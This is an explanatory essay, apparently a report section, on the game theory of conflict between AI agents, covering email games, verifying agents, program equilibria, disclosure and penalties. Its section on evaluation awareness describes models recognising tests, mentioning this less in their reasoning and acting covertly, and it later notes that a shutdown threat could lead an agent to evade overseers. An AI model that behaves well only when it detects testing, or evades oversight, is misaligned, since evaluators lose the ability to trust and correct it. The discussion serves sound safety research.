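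Ben might ask Anna to confirm that she received his proof, but then she needs to know that he received the confirmation. Rubinstein (1989) showed in *The Electronic Mail Game* that even a very long exchange of confirmations may not be enough. In a version with the Stag Hunt payoffs, both know that Anna is peaceful, and Ben has a 30 per cent chance of being hostile. If he is peaceful, his computer sends hers proof of it. Her computer automatically confirms receipt, his confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1 per cent chance of going missing, which ends the exchange.

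The argument, which follows the same pattern as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*, starts with the shortest exchanges:

1. If Anna receives nothing, Ben is hostile with a probability of about 98 per cent, so she attacks.
2. If Ben is peaceful but gets no reply, either his proof or her confirmation went missing. The proof is slightly more likely to be the missing message, because her computer could confirm only if the proof arrived. There is therefore a chance of just over one half that Anna received nothing and will attack, so Ben attacks.
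3. If Anna receives the proof but no further message, there is again a chance of just over one half that her confirmation went missing. Ben would then attack, so she attacks.
4. The same reasoning applies after every later message.

When Ben is peaceful, the computers send 100 messages on average before one goes missing. Both agents may know that he is peaceful, know that the other knows, and so on for dozens of levels, yet they still attack. As in the arms-race model, iterated elimination rules out restraint. Agents might hold back if they reasoned only a few steps ahead, or if they could tolerate more than about a 50 per cent chance of attack.

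The confirmations cause this problem. If Ben's computer sent its proof once and Anna's never replied, a peaceful Ben could be 99 per cent sure that she had received it. Both could then hold back, although mutual attack would remain an equilibrium. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* proposes a mediator that informs both players in the same way, and finds that they can choose the riskier but better action if messages rarely fail. With the Stag Hunt payoffs, an agent that received the mediator's report could hold back as long as the other agent's chance of missing it was less than 1/6.

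*Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* (Morris and Shin, 1996) concludes that perfect coordination requires common knowledge. In the version with one message, agents settle for coordination that occasionally fails, though they may not arrive at this solution without help. *Faulty Communication* (Morris, 2000) finds that Rubinstein's result still holds with more realistic timing and more than two players, and may hold even when the players can decide whether to communicate.

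### Letting one side move first

Peaceful agents can avoid much of this difficulty if one acts before the other. In the earlier Stag Hunt where Anna moves first and Ben sees her choice, her threshold is 3/8 instead of 1/6. So she holds back without any signal or inspection if she thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that he is hostile.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that this restraint is the only equilibrium if both sides start with the same moderate mistrust and Ben rarely misreads restraint as an attack. With these payoffs and 30 per cent mistrust on each side, he must misread restraint less than about 11 per cent of the time.

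In the repeated version of the game, the agents take turns to go first. If both can see when one has misread the other, two peaceful agents, Anna and Ben, eventually settle on peace. Anna understands that Ben is reacting to something she didn't do, so she doesn't attack while she waits for him to read her correctly. If only Ben knows what he saw, Anna can't tell whether he is hostile or mistaken. With a 1 per cent rate of misreading, a single mistake in the first round then makes both peaceful agents attack in every later round.

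Agents that remember only the most recent move do only slightly better. After a long time, an agent can infer little about its rival from being in conflict, because a misreading has had so many chances to start one. One side therefore tries peace again. With the same numbers, this happens every 132 rounds, and the agents fail to keep the peace in about 45 per cent of rounds. These results assume that agents care only about the current round. An agent that valued the future might test its rival sooner.

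### What others can check about an AI agent

An inspector of an AI agent could examine several things, and each would answer a different question.

| Object of the check | What a good result establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| **Identity** | Who runs the agent and sent its messages | What they want |
| **Model version** | Which model is running | The effect of its instructions and tools |
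| **Permissions** | What the agent has authority to do | Ways around the limits |
| **Logs** | What the agent did in the past | Missing entries and future plans |
| **Tested behaviour** | How it acted in a trial | Whether it would act the same way elsewhere |

An agent's identity is the easiest thing to check about it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes signed tokens and certificates that an agent can present, and decentralised identifiers for when the two sides have no authority they both trust. Signing each message lets the recipient prove who sent it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes linking an agent to a legal person or company, and issuing certificates that would give assurance about its behaviour and properties.

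A hostile agent can have a valid identity, so checking identity alone would hardly change Anna's belief. The check is useful mainly because other evidence depends on it. A clean inspection of one agent is worthless if its owner can send a different one to the negotiation. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) therefore proposes combining an agent's identifier with a fingerprint of its software, traces of its behaviour and a record of the authority it has been given. The agent could disclose some of these without revealing the rest, which matters because disclosure can cause harm.

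These schemes have a gap when agents delegate work. According to *AI Identity* (2026), no technical standard covers the whole process by which agents receive authority and pass it on. Anna might verify everything about Ben's agent but know nothing about another agent it hands the work to.

Permissions affect the fear of attack most directly, because they limit what an agent can do regardless of its goals. Suppose Anna verifies that Ben's agent has no access to weapons, and estimates that a hostile agent would have a 40 per cent chance of getting around the restriction. Her estimate of the chance of an attack falls from 30 per cent to 12 per cent (0.3 × 0.4), even though she trusts Ben no more than before.

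Shared logs could also help by letting both sides see how each interpreted the other's moves, which would make private misreadings public. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, conflict is temporary when misreadings are public but permanent when they are private. Signatures can show that nobody has altered an entry, but not that the log is complete.

When the agents belong to rival states, inspectors may have to verify the computers as well as the software. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, find that many of the ideal technical methods are not yet feasible, but that greater access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often substitute for them. Much of the problem then becomes political, since each government would have to let its rival's inspectors in.

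*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) reviews the options in six layers, drawing partly on 18 expert interviews. It notes that researchers have proposed many mechanisms but have said little about how to combine them so that each covers another's weak points. This again raises the question of whether the mechanisms fail independently. Without an answer, nobody can work out how much several clean results should lower an agent's belief that it will be attacked.

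Checks only help if agents use them. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) offers a way to measure whether they do. Three copies of a model and a scripted partner try to escape from a room, and the experimenters control how reliable the partner is. An agent can pay a coin to check a puzzle for itself, and trusting a wrong answer can get it eliminated. How often the agent pays to check the partner's puzzle indicates its beliefs without relying on what it says about them.

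### When agents recognise a test

Testing seems the most direct way to learn how an agent would behave in a crisis. An inspector could give it a tempting opportunity to attack. But a hostile agent that recognises the test loses nothing by behaving well, because the opportunity isn't real. In Kydd's model, the first round then has no stakes, so restraint no longer separates hostile agents from peaceful ones.

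There is good evidence that models can often tell test prompts from ordinary ones. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers to make this distinction from the internal activity of six models. For every model, the classifier at the best layer scored above 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This shows that the information is present inside the models, but not that they act on it.

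*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a comparison of two Claude models by the UK's AI Security Institute. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified an interaction as a test 12.5 per cent of the time, and its successor, Opus 4.6, 45.5 per cent of the time. Yet Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested without being asked only 2.3 per cent of the time, down from 11.0 per cent for Opus 4.5. An inspector who looked for such remarks in the models' reasoning would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of tests. Cobben and colleagues found few such remarks in the reasoning records of the models they studied, but this is therefore weak evidence that the models took those stories as real.

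Recognizing a test can also change what models do. The same paper cites experiments by Schoen and colleagues in which adding or removing a model's thoughts about being tested changed how often it acted covertly.

A test reassures Anna less if a hostile agent is more likely to recognise it, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a hostile agent attacks in 90 per cent of the tests that it mistakes for real situations, and always behaves well in tests that it recognises. If it recognises 12.5 per cent of tests, a test catches it 79 per cent of the time, and a pass lowers Anna's estimate of the chance that the agent is hostile from 30 to about 8 per cent. If it recognises 45.5 per cent, a test catches it only 49 per cent of the time, and a pass lowers her estimate to about 18 per cent, which is still high enough for her to attack.

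These figures aren't evidence that either Claude model is hostile, and the recognition rates would differ for other tests. Models that notice a test may behave well for innocent reasons, such as having learned in training what testers want. But Anna can't tell from the outside whether a model's reasons are innocent.

Repeating the test wouldn't help much if the same agents recognised it every time. If 45.5 per cent of hostile agents always recognised it, no number of passes could bring her belief that the agent is hostile below about 16 per cent, barely under the threshold. Better evidence would come from occasions when the agent could have gained by attacking but held back, though these are hard to arrange safely. Limits on permissions avoid the problem because they can work even if the agent knows someone is checking.

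## When transparency encourages escalation, and how penalties change the game

When Ben gave up some of his weapons in the previous section, Anna's estimate of the chance that he was hostile fell from 30 to 12.5 per cent. In the Stag Hunt, that was enough to stop her attacking. Suppose they are playing Chicken instead, and that a hostile Ben would escalate while a peaceful one would yield. At 30 per cent, holding back earns Anna 2.4 on average and escalating earns 0.5, so she holds back. At 12.5 per cent, holding back earns 2.75 and escalating earns about 3.1, so she escalates, and Ben is in more danger than if he had kept his weapons.

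Peaceful agents can lose even if they reveal nothing. Suppose one agent in five always escalates in Chicken and nobody can tell which. As explained earlier, everyone else should then hold back, and peaceful agents get 3 each when they meet. But if aggressors can prove that they always escalate, they have a reason to offer that proof, because a rival that knows escalating would cause a crash will yield. Any agent that offers no proof must then be peaceful, so Ben escalates against it, and it gets 1 instead of 3.

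*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) describes a similar problem for an AI that knows how strong a defender is. If the defender is strong, the AI has every reason to prove it publicly, because the attacker will then stay away. An attacker that sees no proof can therefore conclude that the defender is weak. The defender would do better if the AI could commit in advance to revealing nothing, but without that commitment the attacker won't believe that the AI's silence is uninformative.

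### Telling models that the other side will yield

Cobben and colleagues produced a similar effect in language models. They added a short paragraph to each of their 1,535 stories. The paragraph described one of five arrangements: a message from the other side, a binding contract, a mediator, a penalty or a side payment. They wrote each paragraph in four styles, such as formal or moralising, and tested all 20 versions on six models.

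Without any of the five arrangements, the models reached the highest total payoff in 62 per cent of stories. All five raised the average, by between 3 percentage points (contracts) and 31 (the mediator). But in Chicken, messages raised the share of stories in which both sides escalated from 6 per cent to 26 per cent, and contracts raised it to 38 per cent.

The crashes resulted from the wording of the messages and contracts, which described to each model only what the other side would do. In Chicken, each copy of a model read that the other had promised to swerve, or was legally bound to, so it had a good reason to keep going.

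Real contracts would have prevented these crashes, because a driver who is bound to swerve can't also keep going. In the experiment, no contract bound either copy, and when both escalated, each was wrong to believe the other would yield. The result is therefore poor evidence about contracts but useful evidence about beliefs, because the models escalated more often after reading that the other side would yield, as best responders would in Chicken.

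The mediator's success is harder to interpret, because the mediator recommended the action that would lead to a good joint outcome without giving any information about the other side. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, following that advice is strictly dominated. The models may have followed it because it came from a respected adviser, in which case they might also follow a dishonest one.

A mediator could also help agents that follow advice only when doing so benefits them, as long as it keeps some of the advice secret. Suppose that in Chicken it tells each agent privately what to do. In 70 per cent of cases it tells both to hold back, in 15 per cent it tells Anna to escalate and Ben to hold back, and in the other 15 per cent it does the reverse. If Anna hears "hold back", there is about an 18 per cent chance (15 in 85) that Ben heard "escalate". That is above her threshold for holding back, so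 she obeys. If she hears "escalate", she knows that Ben will hold back, so she also obeys. They never crash, and each averages 3. But if the mediator published both recommendations, each agent would want to escalate whenever it saw that the other had been told to hold back.

### Agents that read each other's code

AI agents could be far more open with each other than people can, because one program can read another. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, studied games in which each player submits a program that can compare itself with the other player's program before choosing an action. The programs are in equilibrium if neither player would gain by submitting a different one. The simplest useful program has two lines:

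1. If the other program is identical to this one, hold back.
2. Otherwise, escalate.

The table gives the first player's payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma when each player chooses between this matching program and two simpler ones.

| | Other matches | Other always escalates | Other always holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Match** | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| **Always escalate** | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| **Always hold back** | 0 | 0 | 3 |

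If both players submit the matching program, both hold back and get 3. If only one does, the other player gets at most 1, because the matching program then escalates. Always holding back is still strictly dominated, but always escalating is no longer the dominant choice. Matching never does worse than the other two programs, and it does better than both against a copy of itself. According to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), McAfee and Howard found such programs in the 1980s.

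Tennenholtz also proved that programs can support any outcome the players could otherwise produce, as long as each player gets at least as much as the others can't stop it from getting. In Chicken that amount is 1, because a player can always yield. Mutual restraint meets this condition, but so does Anna always escalating and getting 5 while Ben always yields and gets 1.

Anna can easily reach the second outcome by submitting a program that always escalates. If Ben's program reads hers and chooses the best reply, it yields. Ben would have been better off if Anna had known that his program couldn't read hers. This is the commitment race described earlier, and open code makes it easier to win because it proves the commitment is real. If both submit programs that always escalate, they crash.

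Committing to always escalate fails in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the other side's best reply is to escalate too. Letting agents read each other's code is therefore more likely to help when escalation is dominant than when it works only if the other side backs down.

Revealing a plan can steer another player without any threat. *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026) gives an example in which the first player judges each option by its worst possible result. The second player truthfully commits to a later move, which removes one of those bad results, changes the first player's choice and raises the second player's payoff from 2 to 3.

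### Programs that tolerate differences

Matching programs are fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy, which doesn't change its behavior, would make the other copy defect against it. Two developers who independently had the same idea would end up in conflict.

One solution is a program that cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) used mathematical logic to build such programs. They can cooperate with programs whose code differs from theirs, and they never cooperate with one that defects. But Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about the output of a large neural network.

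A program could instead run the other program and see what it does. But if both do this, each could end up simulating the other simulating it, without end. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this with a program that holds back immediately with a small probability and otherwise copies what the other program does against it. If the probability is 5 per cent, a chain of simulations between two such programs contains 20 runs on average before one of them holds back immediately. Each earlier run in the chain then copies that choice, so both programs hold back. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a program that always escalates against this one gets 5 in the 5 per cent of cases when it holds back and 1 otherwise. That averages 1.2, compared with the 3 each program gets when both hold back.

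With three players, each simulation can start two more, so the process may never finish. Cooper and colleagues fix this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers, which determines in advance how many levels of simulation to run. A simulated program receives a shortened list and can't detect that it is in a simulation. This is essential because a program that could detect it might hold back in the simulation and escalate in reality, like a hostile agent that recognises a safety test.

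These results assume that players can see the code that will run. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) warns that revealing source code may be impractical and that different agents' commitments may be incompatible. Developers also have commercial and security reasons to keep their code private.

### Inspections that help an attacker

Openness can also show a rival where to strike. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this is the main reason states seldom agree to limit their weapons. Inspections must reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it learns than keep the agreement. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both requirements.

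In the Stag Hunt inspection example from the previous section, Anna thought there was a 30 per cent chance that Ben was hostile, and an inspection had to catch 53 per cent of hostile preparations to reassure her. Suppose that a more thorough inspection can make her more confident that Ben is peaceful, but also makes a surprise attack on him more rewarding. If a perfect inspection would raise her payoff for attacking a peaceful Ben from 3 to 3.5, and a less thorough one would raise it proportionately less, the required detection rate rises to about 70 per cent. If a perfect inspection would raise that payoff to 4, no detection rate below 100 per cent is enough.

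Iraq faced this choice after the Gulf War. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but Coe and Vaynman argue that it still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help it overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured the outside world, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of that period limited only large warships, which each side could count through espionage.

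The arms races in their cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. This makes the cases important, but it doesn't show how much of the spending resulted from this trade-off, since states had other reasons to arm. The Cold War evidence is more persuasive because it allows a comparison between two rounds of negotiations, held at different times, over the same class of nuclear missiles. The governments agreed to inspections only after they came to see the risks of openness as mild.

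The trade-off could be severe for AI agents. Coe and Vaynman expect it to be worse for weapons that are small, resemble civilian technology or share a site with other secrets, and they suggest that cyber weapons would be harder to limit than warships. An agent's code has all three features. An inspector checking the code for hostile plans might also discover which inputs make the agent fail.

### Disclosure on conditions

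An agent might solve this problem by revealing its secrets only to a rival that is bound not to exploit them. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) illustrates the idea with a dispute between two countries, to which we can add numbers.

Suppose Anna and Ben dispute territory worth 10, and each would lose 1 by fighting, whoever wins. Ben would win a war 70 per cent of the time if his army is strong and 30 per cent if it is weak, so he expects 6 from war if he is strong and 2 if he is weak. Anna thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that he is strong. If she offers him 6, he accepts either way and she keeps 4. If she offers 2, a weak Ben accepts and she keeps 8, but a strong Ben goes to war, from which she expects 2. The lower offer gives her 6.2 on average, so she makes it and accepts a 30 per cent chance of war.

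If Anna inspected Ben, she would learn that he is strong and offer him 6. But she would also learn which of two sites is his weak point. If she made a sneak attack on the right site, she would gain 1 and he would lose 3. If she attacked the wrong one, she would lose 2. She won't risk guessing without an inspection, but after one she would attack and leave Ben with 3, so he prefers war.

Now suppose each side can submit a program that reads the other's. Ben's program reveals his secrets only if Anna's is committed to giving him 6.5 if he is strong and to leaving the weak point alone. If Ben is strong, he gets 6.5 instead of 6, and Anna gets 3.5 instead of 2. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that conditional disclosure can always support an efficient outcome, one where nobody can do better without making someone else worse off. They also give a version that tolerates differences between programs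 but is slightly exploitable.

The paper describes this as an ideal that no present AI system or human institution can meet. An agent would have to show that the code it shares actually controls its behaviour, and the other side might learn its private information by reading that code. One remedy the paper suggests is a sealed environment in which copies of the agents inspect each other and report only what both agents have agreed to reveal. If a copy tries to leak anything else, the environment deletes everything inside it. But agents that different developers trained separately may still be unable to interpret each other's commitments.

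### Penalties that make escalation dominated

All these measures work by changing what agents believe, so they can fail if an agent draws the wrong conclusion or is playing a different game from the one its designers had in mind. A large enough penalty for escalating works whatever the agent believes about its rival.

Suppose an agent that escalates receives a penalty of x, whatever the other agent does. In Chicken, if the other player holds back, escalating then earns 5 − x and holding back earns 3, so escalating is worse if x is above 2. If the other player escalates, escalating earns −10 − x and holding back earns 1, so escalating is worse with any penalty. A penalty above 2 therefore makes escalation strictly dominated.

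In the Stag Hunt, escalating against a player who holds back was already worse than holding back, since it earned 3 instead of 4. Against a player who escalates, escalating with a penalty of x earns 1 − x instead of −4, so it is worse only if x is above 5. In each game, the penalty must exceed the most an agent could gain by escalating.

| Game | Gain from escalating if the other holds back | Gain if the other escalates | Penalty needed |
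|---|---|---|---|
| **Stag Hunt** | −1 | 5 | Above 5 |
| **Chicken** | 2 | −11 | Above 2 |
| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | 2 | 1 | Above 2 |

Smaller penalties still help. In Chicken, a penalty of 1 lowers the threshold from 15 to 8 per cent, so before escalating, an agent must be more confident that its rival will yield. In the Stag Hunt, a penalty of 2 raises the threshold from 1/6 to 1/2. With any larger penalty, agents that start training by acting at random would learn to hold back instead of attacking, even though escalation isn't dominated.

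In these examples, deterring escalation takes a larger penalty when the motive is fear than when it is greed. Deterring fearful agents also raises a question of fairness, because the penalty in the Stag Hunt has to apply even to an agent that escalates while under attack. If the rules excuse self-defence, an agent that is certain of an attack still gets 1 by escalating and −4 by holding back, so escalating remains its best response. Compensation would reduce the penalty needed. If the attacker's fine, x, goes to any victim that held back, then holding back against an attacker earns −4 + x and escalating earns 1 − x, so a fine above 2.5 is enough.

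### When the penalty is uncertain

Enforcers won't catch every offence. If they penalise an escalation with probability r, the expected penalty is r times the full penalty. To deter escalation in Chicken, the expected penalty must exceed 2, so the full penalty must be above 8 if enforcers catch one escalation in four and above 20 if they catch one in ten. Such large penalties may be impossible to collect. If an agent or its owner has only 10 to lose, no penalty can deter escalation when enforcers catch one case in ten.

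Whether the penalty deters an agent depends on the agent's own estimate of r, so beliefs matter again, but now they are beliefs about the enforcer. An agent that escalates because it expects to win may also expect winning to protect it from punishment. In Chicken, a penalty that applies only after a crash can't make escalation dominated, however large the penalty, because an agent that is certain its rival will yield expects no crash. The penalty would still deter less confident agents. For example, a crash penalty of 13 would lower the threshold from 15 to about 8 per cent.

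Uncertain penalties also weaken the guarantees about learning. Suppose the penalty in Chicken is 12 and applies one time in four. Against a rival that holds back, escalating earns 5 in three rounds out of four and −7 in the fourth. That averages 2, less than the 3 from holding back, so an agent that compares averages will stop escalating. But escalating does better in 75 per cent of rounds, so it isn't empirically dominated, and Nisan and Zerah's theorem doesn't guarantee that a domination-avoiding agent will drop it. A certain penalty of 3 would reduce the average payoff by the same amount and make the theorem apply. If the penalty is rarer still, an agent may never learn of it. With a 2 per cent chance of being caught each time, an agent that escalates 50 times has a 36 per cent chance of never being caught.

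### Who could penalise an AI agent

Developers are in the best position to penalise an agent during training, because they can subtract the penalty from its reward. But they have little reason to do so if the escalation benefits them, as it might benefit a company in a price war or a government in a military dispute. A marketplace or other platform could require a deposit from every agent and keep it after an offence, or exclude the agent. Courts could fine the person or company responsible, but they would need a reliable way to trace an agent to its owner.

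Rival states have no such authority above them. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state that detects cheating punishes it by ending the agreement, which can lead to an arms race or war. That punishment also hurts the state that imposes it, so it has the same credibility problem as any other threat that would harm whoever carried it out. DiGiovanni and Clifton see conditional commitments as most useful in these cases, where no central institution can enforce cooperation.

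A fine on the owner affects the agent only if its training or instructions make it care about the owner's losses. The threat of being switched off may not deter an agent, and if it does value staying on, the threat could give it a reason to evade its overseers. Taking away its access to weapons or money is more dependable because that limits what it can do next, whether or not it cares about losing them.

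The penalty test by Cobben and colleagues suggests that language models respond to the idea of a penalty. In the standard version, a model read that it had signed a binding contract and would face "substantial monetary penalties" if it didn't take the recommended action. This raised the average score across the six games, though by less than the mediator did. But the models lost nothing by breaking the contract, and the prompts didn't include the size of the penalties. A model could have complied because it had read what it agreed to do, without weighing the penalty. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving models the payoffs of Chicken with stated penalties of 1, 1.9, 2.1 and 3, and telling them that the other side will yield. A model that weighs the penalty should stop escalating once the penalty passes 2.
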